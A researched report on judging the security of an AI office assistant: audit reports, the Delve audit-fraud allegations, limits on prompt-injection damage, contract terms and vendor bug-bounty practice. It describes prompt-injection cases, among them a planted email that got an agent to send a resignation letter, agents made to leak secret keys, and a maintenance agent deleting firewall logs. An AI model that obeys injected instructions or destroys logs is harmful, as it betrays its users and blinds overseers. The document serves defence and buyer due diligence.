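SOC 2 belongs to the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and only a licensed accounting firm can issue the report. The vendor's managers define the system, describe its controls and assert that the controls meet the AICPA's criteria. The accountant then tests the controls and gives an opinion rather than a certification, though vendors often call themselves "SOC 2 certified" or "SOC 2 compliant". According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, accountants never use the word "compliance" in these examinations.

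A Type II test usually works by sampling. If a vendor says it cancels the accounts of departing staff within one working day, the auditor gets a list of everyone who left during the period, picks 25, and compares their leaving dates with the dates their accounts closed. This is good at catching a control that fails often, but it can easily miss one that rarely fails. If the vendor was late in 5 per cent of cases, the chance that all 25 accounts in the sample were closed on time is about 28 per cent (0.95 to the power of 25). A single lapse, like the one key that LiteLLM never revoked, is even harder to catch. If a company had 200 keys to revoke in a year and missed one, a sample of 25 would include it one time in eight.

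ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems, the procedures a company uses to identify risks, choose controls, check that they work and correct them when they don't. A company can leave out some of the standard's suggested controls if it gives a reason, and it records its choices in a Statement of Applicability. A buyer should ask for this document as well as the certificate, and should read the scope printed on the certificate, which may cover an office or an older product and not the AI assistant.

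ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. The company has to assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess how they could affect people, and monitor them. The standard sets no maximum attack success rate. In principle, a vendor could hold the certificate while its assistant followed the instructions in one hostile email in ten, provided the vendor had assessed this risk and accepted it under its own procedure.

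This helps explain why at least 18 of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index had a documented compliance standard but no public information on third-party testing.

AIUC-1 comes much closer to the tests that supporters of AI-specific testing want. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also arranges insurance against failures of AI agents, wrote the standard. It covers security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability, and effects on society. Every three months, outsiders have to test the agent for, among other things, resistance to hostile inputs, harmful or invented answers, and unsafe tool calls. In October 2026 the AICPA joined AIUC in offering a certification. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems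 and agents.

AIUC's insurance business gives it a reason to keep the tests hard, because an insurer that certifies weak products will have to pay claims on them, but AIUC also earns more if more vendors pass. A buyer can't tell from the certificate which incentive is stronger, so it should ask for the test report and check whether the testers adapted their attacks to the product and how many attempts they made. Three months is also a long time between tests for a product whose vendor may change the model or standing instructions in any week.

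### How to read a SOC 2 report

A SOC 2 report is confidential, so the firm normally has to sign an agreement before the vendor sends it. It contains the auditor's opinion, the managers' assertion, a description of the system and, in a Type II report, a long list of controls with the auditor's tests and results. Many buyers check only that the opinion is "unqualified", which means the auditor found the criteria met. A qualified opinion means the auditor found a significant problem in part of the system, and an adverse opinion means the problems were widespread.

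**System boundary.** A SOC 2 report's system description should name the product the firm is buying. If a vendor recently added an AI assistant to a document-storage service, its report may cover only the storage. The description also lists which of the AICPA's five categories the auditor examined. Security is compulsory, while availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional, but a report on an assistant that reads email should cover confidentiality. In HITRUST's *The Assurance Gap*, only four of 103 reports from 37 audit firms covered all five categories. HITRUST sells a rival certificate, so it has a reason to stress the weaknesses of SOC 2, but a buyer can check which categories any report covers within a minute.

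**Period.** If the firm reads a report in December that covers January to June, the auditor has tested nothing from the past five months. Vendors often fill the gap by writing a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, but no auditor tests this letter. A change of model during those months may well be important, so the firm should ask about it directly.

**Excluded suppliers.** Auditors can leave a vendor's suppliers out of the examination, a practice accountants call the carve-out method. HITRUST found that all the reports in its sample excluded every supplier. For the office assistant, this would exclude the cloud company and the model's developer. The report should at least name them and list the controls that the vendor assumes they have. The firm can then ask for the suppliers' own reports, although these will have exclusions too.

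The report also lists controls that the vendor expects its customers to operate, such as closing the accounts of departing employees or choosing which folders the assistant can open. The auditor's opinion assumes that customers do these things. A clean report on the vendor does not protect a firm's confidential folders if half of them are open to all staff.

An exception is a case where the auditor found that a control hadn't worked. One employee completing training a week late is minor, but a former engineer still being able to log in to the live system is serious. The vendor usually adds a response, and the buyer can ask for evidence of the repair. The buyer should also look at how the auditor tested each control. "Inquiry" means that the auditor asked somebody, which is weak evidence on its own. Inspecting records or repeating the check provides much stronger evidence.

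The vendor chooses which controls the report covers, so an important one may be missing. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, is a basic defence against stolen passwords. In HITRUST's sample, 77 per cent of reports included a control requiring it for remote access and 30 per cent included one for administrators' accounts, but only 24 per cent included both. A vendor may well use multi-factor authentication without listing it, but then no auditor has checked it.

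Controls on model behaviour are optional too. *AI controls for SOC 2 reports*, by the audit firm Baker Tilly, calls it critical to bring AI-specific risks into the existing framework, and a vendor can already do this by stating suitable controls. The buyer should search the list of tests for terms such as "prompt injection", "model change" and "red team". If none appear, the auditor has examined the software and staff around the assistant but not what the assistant does.

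Even a relevant control may be weaker than it looks. If a vendor states that it runs a prompt injection test before every release and blocks any release that fails, the auditor will check that the test ran and that failed releases didn't go out. The auditor generally won't judge whether the test was any good, so a vendor that reruns an old list of attacks each time can get a clean audit result.

The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 framework. It published draft criteria in October 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). In November it also proposed new rules on how vendors describe their systems (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). The accounting firm KPMG expects the new criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI. Until the AICPA adopts them, buyers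 will be reading reports based on the current criteria.

### The Delve affair

Reading an audit report carefully is wasted effort if the auditor didn't carry out the tests. In March 2026, anonymous critics alleged that auditors hadn't done so for hundreds of SOC 2 reports prepared through Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies get through security audits.

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 after dropping out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and investors soon valued it at $300 million, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper. Delve promised to cut the work of an audit from months to days. Dozens of companies sell similar software, and some of it is useful because it can pull evidence directly from a client's systems instead of relying on staff to send screenshots.

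In February 2026, Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, had already warned in the Journal of Accountancy about cheap reports that were "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". O'Brien didn't name a company, and Schellman competes with the firms that produce such reports.

The allegations against Delve grew out of a leak in December 2025. Several hundred clients received an anonymous email telling them that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their confidential audit reports had been open to the public, and that the reports were fraudulent. Staff at some of these clients compared notes, and in March one of them published the results under a pseudonym. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that:

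- Delve gave clients ready-made evidence to accept, including minutes of board meetings that never took place;
- Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before anyone had independently reviewed the evidence;
- more than 99 per cent of recent clients went to one of two audit firms, which signed what they received;
- clients could publish a trust page full of security measures before they had done any work.

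DeepDelver also said that Delve first asked for $15,000 for its service, then lowered the price to $6,000 with an ISO 27001 certificate and a 200-hour penetration test included. By DeepDelver's own account, the client knew the policies it adopted were inaccurate but had no time to rewrite them. If that is true, the client's customers received false statements from a company that could have corrected them.

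*Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by the security research company IANS, summarises a comparison of the leaked reports. The analysis found that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical boilerplate, including the same grammatical errors. It also found that all 259 Type II reports had the same auditor's conclusions word for word, including a sentence with a missing word.

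Delve denied the allegations in its *Response to Misleading Claims*, which says that the company is only a software platform and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue every final report. The response describes the board minutes and policies as templates for clients to edit, and attributes the similar wording to standard sets of controls that many clients share.

This explanation accounts for some of the overlap, since auditors' opinions follow standard wording and two clients that adopt the same controls will have similar descriptions of them. It doesn't easily explain why the conclusions for 259 companies are all missing the same word, which suggests that nobody read the text closely before signing it. Even so, copied text can't show whether an auditor looked at the evidence. The auditors' working papers would be a much better guide to that, because they should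 record the samples the auditors drew and what they found.

Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later conceded more in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve removed some audit firms from its network, offered all active customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, and stopped any automation that interacted with auditors' work. But Kaushik also called the posts a smear campaign that mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots, and alleged that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences to steal its data. The allegation of theft may be true, but how the critics obtained the reports has little bearing on whether the audits were genuine.

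Some of the consequences are documented. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, which Kocalar described as "parting ways", according to The Tech. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that clients including Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x announced they were moving to Delve's rivals. The AICPA says in a notice on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor. The notice gives no findings and doesn't name Delve, although the description fits.

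Chio (2026) pointed out in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that the central accusation of fraud had not been proved by late May. Chio, who runs a company that sells software for assessing vendors, thinks the affair exposed a weakness that existed before Delve, which is that a buyer who trusts a report has no direct evidence that the audit took place.

The Delve affair weakens the argument that sharing an audit saves money. When 500 customers rely on one audit, they avoid paying for 499 more, but if that audit is worthless, it misleads all of them, and they are unlikely to notice. A buyer could have read one of Delve's reports carefully and found nothing odd, because the repetition showed only when somebody compared hundreds of them.

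### Independence, accreditation and liability

Defenders of auditing reply that the profession already has safeguards against bad auditors, and that the answer is to enforce them. Companies also pay their own financial auditors, and investors still find audited accounts more useful than unaudited ones.

The main safeguard is independence, which means that auditors must not design or run the controls they examine, and must choose the tests and reach the conclusions themselves. Software companies that refer clients to auditors put pressure on that independence. An audit firm that gets most of its work from one such company has a reason to meet the company's deadlines and avoid disappointing the company's customers. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, complains in the Journal of Accountancy that these companies try to dictate how auditors work without understanding auditors'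 professional standards.

IANS advises companies to get written confirmation that the auditor designed its own tests and received no pre-drafted conclusions, and to find out whether the auditor has a business relationship with the software company. The example firm can put the same questions to its vendor and also ask how many audits the auditor completes in a year and how many qualified staff it has.

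Accounting firms also inspect each other's work in a system called peer review. A reviewer who opens only one file may find nothing wrong with it, for the same reason that a buyer would. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes instructions that the AICPA issued in May 2026 to address this problem. If an auditor's timetable looks unreasonably short, the reviewer should consider comparing several SOC 2 files, often about five, from different partners. Work that isn't tailored to the client, with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, doesn't meet professional standards. By that rule, Delve's explanation that its clients shared templates would not excuse an auditor who also ran identical tests on all of them.

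Comparing files is a sensible remedy because it lets at least one person see the repetition. But peer review happens after the auditor has issued the reports, so it can't protect customers who have already relied on them. The results may also be hard to find. The AICPA has a public website for looking up accounting firms, but Secureframe, which sells compliance software, points out that firms can choose to hide their ratings. A buyer can ask the vendor for its auditor's latest peer review and treat a refusal as a bad sign.

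For ISO certificates, the safeguard is accreditation. The company that issues one should be accredited by a national body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, which checks its competence and impartiality. Unaccredited companies can issue certificates that look much the same, so a buyer should check for the accreditation body's mark and confirm the certificate in that body's records. Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 is still new, because ISO/IEC 42006, the standard that sets out what its auditors need to know, was published only in 2025.

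The remaining safeguard is liability. State boards can revoke an accountant's licence, and Linton notes that the AICPA's code can hold accountants liable for false claims that others make on their behalf. This gives auditors a reason to be careful, but it may do little for the example firm. The vendor hired the auditor, and the report restricts who may rely on it, so a customer who loses data will often struggle to recover money from the auditor. IANS warns that companies that relied on a flawed certificate may be liable themselves.

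The firm has a better chance of holding its vendor responsible, because the two have a contract. The contract can require the vendor to warrant that its SOC 2 report is accurate, to tell customers promptly if the auditor withdraws the report or issues a qualified one, and to let the firm commission its own test if that happens. A large vendor may refuse to negotiate these terms with a firm of 2,000 people. A smaller vendor may agree in order to win the business, but it may have less money to pay a claim.

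## The view that buyers should plan for the vendor's security to fail

Testing, reporting channels and audits are meant to make a successful attack less likely. Some security specialists prefer to assume that an attack will eventually succeed, and to limit in advance what the attacker could take or do. They think the example firm's own settings matter more than the vendor's security documents, because those settings still apply after the vendor's defences against prompt injection fail.

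### Why vendors don't promise to stop prompt injection

Several companies that build AI agents say they can't rule out prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the agent in its web browser, compares the problem to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes it as a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all language models. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP was still calling it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026. *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's chief, Mick McNeil, as saying that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection".

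These statements suit the people who make them. A vendor that calls the problem unsolvable has an excuse when a customer loses data, and McNeil sells an agent platform. But vendors also have a commercial reason not to tell customers that attackers can hijack their products, and government agencies with nothing to sell give similar advice. David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, which led to about a decade of break-ins before most websites adopted safer designs.

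In May 2026 six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It says that gaps in today's evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably, though it doesn't say that prompt injection is unfixable. Until the methods mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out the example firm's assistant, which reads clients' email, so a firm that buys one is accepting more risk than the agencies recommend.

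Newer models resist prompt injection much better than those of 2025, so the firm will need its limits on the assistant's access less often. But a successful attack can still do as much damage, because the attacker can use everything the assistant can reach.

### The three conditions for harm

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, sets out three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

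- the agent reads text that an attacker could have written;
- it has access to private data;
- it can communicate with the outside world.

The example firm's assistant would meet all three conditions. If the firm removes any one of them, the theft fails however cleverly the attacker words an email and however many times they try. Unlike a filter, removing a permission doesn't depend on recognising a hostile email. Willison therefore criticises filters that vendors advertise as catching 95 per cent of attacks, which he regards as a failing grade in web security.

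It is easy to overlook that an assistant with no messaging tool can still leak data. If it can open a web address, load an image or show the employee a link to click, the address can carry stolen text. Willison lists more than a dozen earlier cases of this kind of theft in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Slack and others. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route that let the data out.

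Meta widens the last condition to include changing something, such as a file or a booking, because an attacker can do harm without stealing data. For example, OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email telling an agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter.

Meta's rule is that an agent should meet no more than two of the three conditions in one session, meaning a run in which the model keeps the same text in view. If a task needs all three, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the developer should add some other reliable check. The firm could apply the rule to its assistant in three ways:

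| Condition removed | How the assistant would change | What the firm would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | It reads mail only from approved senders | Help with mail from new clients and other strangers |
| Private data | It sees public web pages and whatever an employee pastes in | Answers drawn from the firm's own email and files |
| A way to send or act | It drafts messages for employees to send, and can't open outside addresses | Automatic replies and updates |

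According to course slides on agent safety from UT Austin, the task often requires one condition, so the user has to remove another. The firm is buying the assistant to read incoming mail and search files, so sending and acting are the natural things to restrict. Accepting mail only from approved senders would also be unreliable, since a colleague can forward a stranger's email without noticing what is in it.

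An agent can sometimes have all three abilities at different times. Meta gives the example of an agent that researches a question on the web, then permanently loses its outside connection before it opens internal systems. The loss has to be permanent because a stranger's text stays in the session once it is there, and could take effect as soon as the connection came back.

Meta acknowledges that following the rule doesn't make an agent safe in general. An assistant with no access to private data could still obey a stranger's instruction to cancel meetings or send abusive messages to clients. An attacker can also use the assistant to mislead an employee into taking the harmful action. For example, a hostile email could get the assistant to report false bank details for a supplier, and the employee could then pay money into that account without the assistant having sent or changed anything.

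### Limits the firm can set itself

David C recommends a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't search the firm's files, so the assistant shouldn't be able to either while it is reading the stranger's email. The Record reports that David C highlighted a limit whose author accepted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

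A milder version lets the assistant search only the folders for the client an employee is working on, rather than everything the employee could open. This restriction makes some answers incomplete, and an employee may not realise that the assistant missed a contract because it couldn't access the folder. Somebody also has to deal with requests for wider access.

An AI assistant should have its own account, so that the firm can see which actions the assistant took and can cut off its access without locking out the employee. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes an imaginary AI purchasing agent with broad access to email, contracts and payments. An attacker breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The actions look legitimate in the logs because a trusted account carried them out. A separate account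 wouldn't have prevented this by itself, though one that could read contracts but not approve payments would have contained much of the damage. Separate accounts also give administrators another set of permissions to maintain and require employees to share some files with the assistant one by one.

If the tokens that connect the assistant to the firm's mail expire after an hour, a thief has at most an hour to use a stolen one. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is done. Short lifetimes may interrupt long overnight tasks and make staff sign in more often. They also do little against an attacker who controls the system that issues new tokens.

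**Approval for outgoing messages.** Requiring approval closes the most obvious way for data to leak, but it takes a lot of staff time. Suppose each of the firm's 2,000 employees has the assistant send ten messages a day, and checking one takes five seconds. Approvals would then take almost 28 hours a day across the firm. People who approve that many messages soon stop reading them, a danger that both Meta and the UT Austin slides mention.

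The firm could ask for approval only when the assistant writes to a new outside address. If that applied to one message in 20, the time spent on approvals would fall to under an hour and a half a day, and each request would be unusual enough to attract attention. An attacker could get around this rule by first sending a harmless question, because the address would no longer be new once it had received a reply. Messages with attachments, or with text copied from confidential folders, should therefore need approval whoever the recipient is. The agencies add that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

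The firm needs its own copy of the logs, because the vendor's copy could be lost in the breach the firm wants to investigate. David C suggests recording the tool calls and possibly all of the model's inputs and outputs. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a run of failed tool calls may be an early warning. The assistant must not be able to alter these logs. In another of the agencies' examples, someone asks a maintenance agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

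Full logs are a second copy of the firm's confidential mail, which the firm then has to protect. They are also very long, and are no use as a warning unless a person or program checks them.

The firm needs a way to switch the product off, and should practise using it before an incident. In a drill, an administrator would revoke the assistant's tokens in the firm's own account system, disconnect it from mail and files, check that scheduled tasks had stopped, and record how long this took. Staff also have to be able to work without the assistant for a few days. This gets harder the more useful the product is, so the firm should repeat the drill as staff come to depend on it.

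Employees can undo much of this by connecting extra tools. An assistant that can only read email becomes dangerous again when someone adds a tool that posts to the web. Willison warns that vendors can't protect customers who combine tools this way, so the firm should let only administrators approve new connections.

### Contract terms that limit the damage

No setting can make a vendor tell the firm about a leak or a change of model, so the firm needs a contract that requires it. It can borrow ideas from a clause for buying products based on language models, effective from 19 October 2026, written by the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the US government's purchasing. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) says the clause covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, which are much like the office assistant. Wiley's *GSA Releases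 Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from a law firm, explains that the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, including terms users accept by clicking.

| Subject | The US federal clause | What the example firm could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Notice within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause | Notice within 72 hours of any suspected access to the firm's data |
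| Model changes | Notice within seven calendar days of a material change that weakens safeguards or worsens performance | Notice before the change, with time to test it |
| Testing | The government may run automated assessments of the model | Written permission to attack a test account, from both the vendor and the model company |
| Suppliers | Duties pass down to subcontractors that handle government data | A list of named suppliers, and notice before the vendor adds one |
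| Suspension | The government may stop using the model at any time | The same right, with no fees while a security problem lasts |
| Exit | After termination for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs stops at 25 per cent of the affected order | Return and deletion of the firm's data by a fixed date, and a contribution to the cost of moving |

The event that starts the 72 hours needs careful wording. PubKGroup summarised the June 2026 draft as requiring notice of incidents, whereas Wiley describes the final clause as requiring notice of a material violation. An attacker could steal data through a flaw that nobody knew about without the vendor breaking any term of the contract, and a firm that had copied only the final wording might then not be notified.

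A vendor can't honestly promise a complete cure for prompt injection, but it can promise that within a few days of confirming a serious report, it will either close the route the attacker used or switch off the affected feature, and tell customers which it has done. Switching off the feature protects the buyer even if the vendor's engineers have no fix.

Liability is usually the hardest term to negotiate. Software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at around a year's fees. If the firm pays $30 a month for each of its 2,000 employees, the cap would be $720,000, which may not cover the loss of its clients' files. The firm can ask for a higher cap for data breaches, but even a generous cap would only compensate it financially. McNeil also says that banks remain accountable when their agents fail, and the firm's clients will probably hold it accountable if the vendor fails.

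The EU has model contract clauses for public bodies buying AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other products, which would normally include an office assistant. The clauses are voluntary and mostly turn duties from the EU's AI Act into contract terms. A private firm could use them as a checklist, but they leave liability and payment to the main contract, so the firm would still have to negotiate the terms that matter most after a leak.

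### Bargaining power, lost features and the vendor's own systems

A firm of 2,000 people can't dictate terms to a large vendor, and even the US government had to compromise. An early draft of its clause gave the government a licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". By June 2026 the GSA had backed away from this. Its new draft also capped decommissioning costs and gave contractors notice and time to fix problems before a termination for cause (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). Microsoft, Palantir and Nvidia still had major objections in August (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). The final clause gave way on some points but was firmer on others, including suspension. The June draft let the government suspend use only until the contractor had dealt with the problem,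 and the final clause removed that limit.

The federal clause may still help smaller customers indirectly. A vendor that sells to US agencies now needs a procedure for telling them about harmful model changes within a week. Sending the same notice to its other customers would take little extra work, so the firm can at least ask for it.

The firm doesn't have to negotiate to use the product's settings, but it can use only the ones the product has. Before signing, it should find out whether administrators can restrict folders, require approval for outside recipients, export complete logs and revoke access themselves. If two assistants are otherwise similar, these controls are a good reason to choose one over the other. A company of 20 people may have nobody to read logs or manage permissions, so its most practical limit is to leave automatic sending switched off.

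Critics are partly right that limits remove features the customer is paying for. Meta admits that its rule doesn't suit some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background, where asking a person for approval is disruptive or ineffective. The loss looks smaller for the office assistant, which probably saves the most time by finding information and drafting replies. An employee needs only a few seconds to read a draft and press send. Meta describes the drawbacks of its rule without measuring them, so the firm should measure them in its own trial.

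The limits can also differ between teams. The agencies recommend starting with little access and autonomy and adding more as evidence accumulates. The firm could let its marketing staff send routine messages automatically after a few months without incident, while staff who handle clients' contracts still approve each one.

The view is weakest when an attacker breaches the vendor's own systems. The attacker doesn't need to deceive the model, so removing one of the three conditions makes no difference. The vendor's servers may hold copies of the firm's email, past prompts and the tokens that open its accounts. Narrow permissions still help a little, because the vendor can't lose files it never received. The firm can also revoke the tokens, but only once it knows about the breach, and some of Drift's customers lost eight days because nobody had told them. The firm therefore depends on the vendor's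 ordinary security and on being told quickly about a breach. Switching the assistant off won't recover what the vendor already holds, so the firm should ask how long the vendor and its suppliers keep prompts and copied files, and choose the shortest period the product allows.

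## How vendors handle reports of AI flaws in practice

The example firm still needs the vendor to fix the flaws that outsiders report and to tell customers about them, however tightly the firm limits its assistant. Evidence on whether vendors do this comes from their published policies, which show what they say they will accept, and from public accounts of particular reports, which show what some vendors did. These accounts are skewed towards slow or disputed cases, because researchers rarely write about a report that a vendor handled promptly and without argument.

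### What the policies accept

Piao and colleagues presented the broadest study of the policies at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They took their vendors from product lists in nine AI categories published by Gartner, a research company whose customers use the lists when deciding what to buy. After merging entries for companies with several products, they had 264 vendors. The sample includes model companies, makers of AI applications and suppliers of tools for building AI, but not businesses that merely put a chatbot on their website.

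For each vendor, the researchers looked for a security.txt file, searched the main bug bounty platforms and the web, and checked the vendor's own site. Forty per cent of the vendors ran a bug bounty, 16 per cent accepted reports under published rules without paying, and 8 per cent gave only a contact address. The remaining 36 per cent, or 96 companies, had no reporting channel that the researchers could find. The researchers may have missed a few channels, but an outsider trying to report a flaw would probably have missed them too.

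Only 48 vendors, or 18 per cent, mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Companies that make models mentioned them much more often (48 per cent) than other vendors. Of these companies, 8 per cent had no reporting channel, compared with 68 per cent of vendors of data science and machine learning platforms.

The researchers then counted how often the policies accepted or excluded each type of flaw. These are some of the results:

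| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the attacker shouldn't see | 9 | 0 |
| Actions the attacker isn't authorised to take | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

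At most 14 of the 264 vendors took a position on prompt injection, so if two of those that accept it changed their position, the acceptance rate would fall from 71 to 57 per cent. The figures also stop in August 2025, and some are out of date. At that time, OpenAI sent reports of model flaws to a separate channel that paid nothing, but since March 2026 its safety bounty has paid for some prompt injections.

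The pattern still fits the outcome view, in which a security breach matters more than how it happened. Vendors nearly always accept reports of model extraction, an AI-specific attack, perhaps because they are the victims.

The most common reason vendors gave for excluding AI flaws, cited by eight, was that reporters often can't show any real effect. Asana, which makes project management software, for example, excludes bugs with "no measurable security impact". Seven vendors said the supposed flaws were expected behaviour, five that they couldn't be reproduced reliably, four that the risk was low, and two that they couldn't be patched.

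Vendors can reasonably require evidence of harm, since this saves engineers from investigating every odd answer. Buyers have more reason to worry when a vendor calls a weakness "expected behaviour", because the vendor has decided to leave the risk with its customers, who may not know about it.

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles:

- **Proactive (46 vendors).** Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage AI reports and explain in some detail what they want. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, add AI products or flaws to their ordinary policy with little explanation. The other eight, which included OpenAI and GitHub, don't count AI problems as vulnerabilities but offer another place to send them.
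- **Silent (115 vendors).** Their policies don't mention AI, although 49 of them use a bounty platform whose report form has categories for AI flaws. Zoom, Samsung and Cursor are in this group.
- **Restrictive (103 vendors).** These have no reporting channel or refuse AI reports.

Of the 103 vendors labelled restrictive, 96 had no channel for reporting any kind of vulnerability. Only seven turned AI reports away, and one of them, the bank Nubank, described its exclusion as temporary. The label therefore makes vendors sound more hostile to AI reports than the researchers found them to be. Most lacked ordinary security practice, which supporters of the ordinary approach would expect them to fix first.

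Policies that mention AI also tend to be better in other ways. About 65 per cent of them committed the vendor to a response time, compared with 31 per cent of the others, and 67 per cent had some form of safe harbour, compared with 18 per cent. This is probably because companies with experienced security teams are more likely to mention AI, commit to response times and offer safe harbour, not because mentioning AI improves a policy. A buyer could therefore treat a mention of AI as a modest sign of a mature programme.

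Payments follow a similar pattern. The researchers found 33 bounty programmes that published what they paid for AI vulnerabilities. Twenty used the same pay scale for AI and other vulnerabilities, nine paid more for AI vulnerabilities than for most ordinary ones of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI vulnerability than for the most severe ordinary one.

The policies poorly match the problems that reach the news. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the publicly reported AI incidents involving vendors in the sample, but only 5 per cent of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The comparison exaggerates the mismatch somewhat, because the incident database relies heavily on press coverage. Journalists can see a chatbot's offensive reply, but they may not learn of a data leak that a company quietly repairs or never notices.

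The survey's main limitation is that it examined vendors' policies rather than how they handled reports. A vendor that says nothing about AI flaws may fix a prompt injection the same day, while one with an excellent policy may take months. The study may also be a poor guide to small companies that build a product on somebody else's model, as the example firm's vendor does. A preliminary look by the researchers suggested that such companies had not yet begun to address AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

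### EchoLeak

Microsoft's handling of EchoLeak, an email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the clearest case of a vendor treating prompt injection as an ordinary vulnerability. Aim reported it privately in January 2025, Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, and the two companies disclosed it publicly on 11 June. Microsoft assigned it the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and a severity of 9.3 out of 10, and told customers in its advisory that they didn't need to do anything.

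Microsoft disclosed the flaw even though it knew of no attacks and customers had no update to install. It had announced in June 2024 that it would issue CVEs for critical vulnerabilities in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install. Without that policy, the example firm would have had to learn from Aim's publicity that an email from a stranger could have extracted its files.

The fix was finished four months after the report, well beyond the 90 days that Google's Project Zero normally allows. Aim kept the details private throughout, which protected customers as long as nobody else found the same flaw. A less patient researcher might have published the details before the fix was finished.

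### Coding agents connected to GitHub

Microsoft also owns GitHub, which handled a similar problem quite differently. Software teams can set up jobs that run on GitHub automatically when someone proposes a change or reports a bug. Several AI companies sell agents that work inside these jobs. On a public project, a stranger can write the text the agent reads, and the job often holds passwords and keys that give access to the project's code.

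In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan described prompt injection attacks against three such agents: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Each attack could make the agent reveal secret keys. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped with the research, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

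The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* gives the history of the reports. Guan submitted the Anthropic flaw in October 2025. Anthropic asked whether the same method could steal more sensitive keys, and Guan confirmed it could. In November the company raised the severity from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid $100. It also updated a security section in the product's documentation. GitHub at first called its flaw a "known issue" that it couldn't reproduce, then paid $500 in March 2026. Google paid an undisclosed amount.

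None of the three vendors had assigned a CVE or published an advisory by the time Guan went public. Guan says in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) that some users were certainly still on a vulnerable version because they had pinned their tools to it. Pinning protected some LiteLLM customers from malicious updates in March, but customers who pin a version rely on the vendor to announce when it becomes unsafe, since they are unlikely to reread the documentation every month to check for a warning.

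The vendors should have published advisories, because customers could have replaced their keys or stopped the agents from reading text written by strangers. The vendors could argue that an advisory normally names the update that removes a vulnerability, and that no update removes prompt injection, but that is only a reason to word the advisory carefully. Anthropic itself scored the flaw as critical, and it would be odd to tell a researcher that without telling the people exposed to it.

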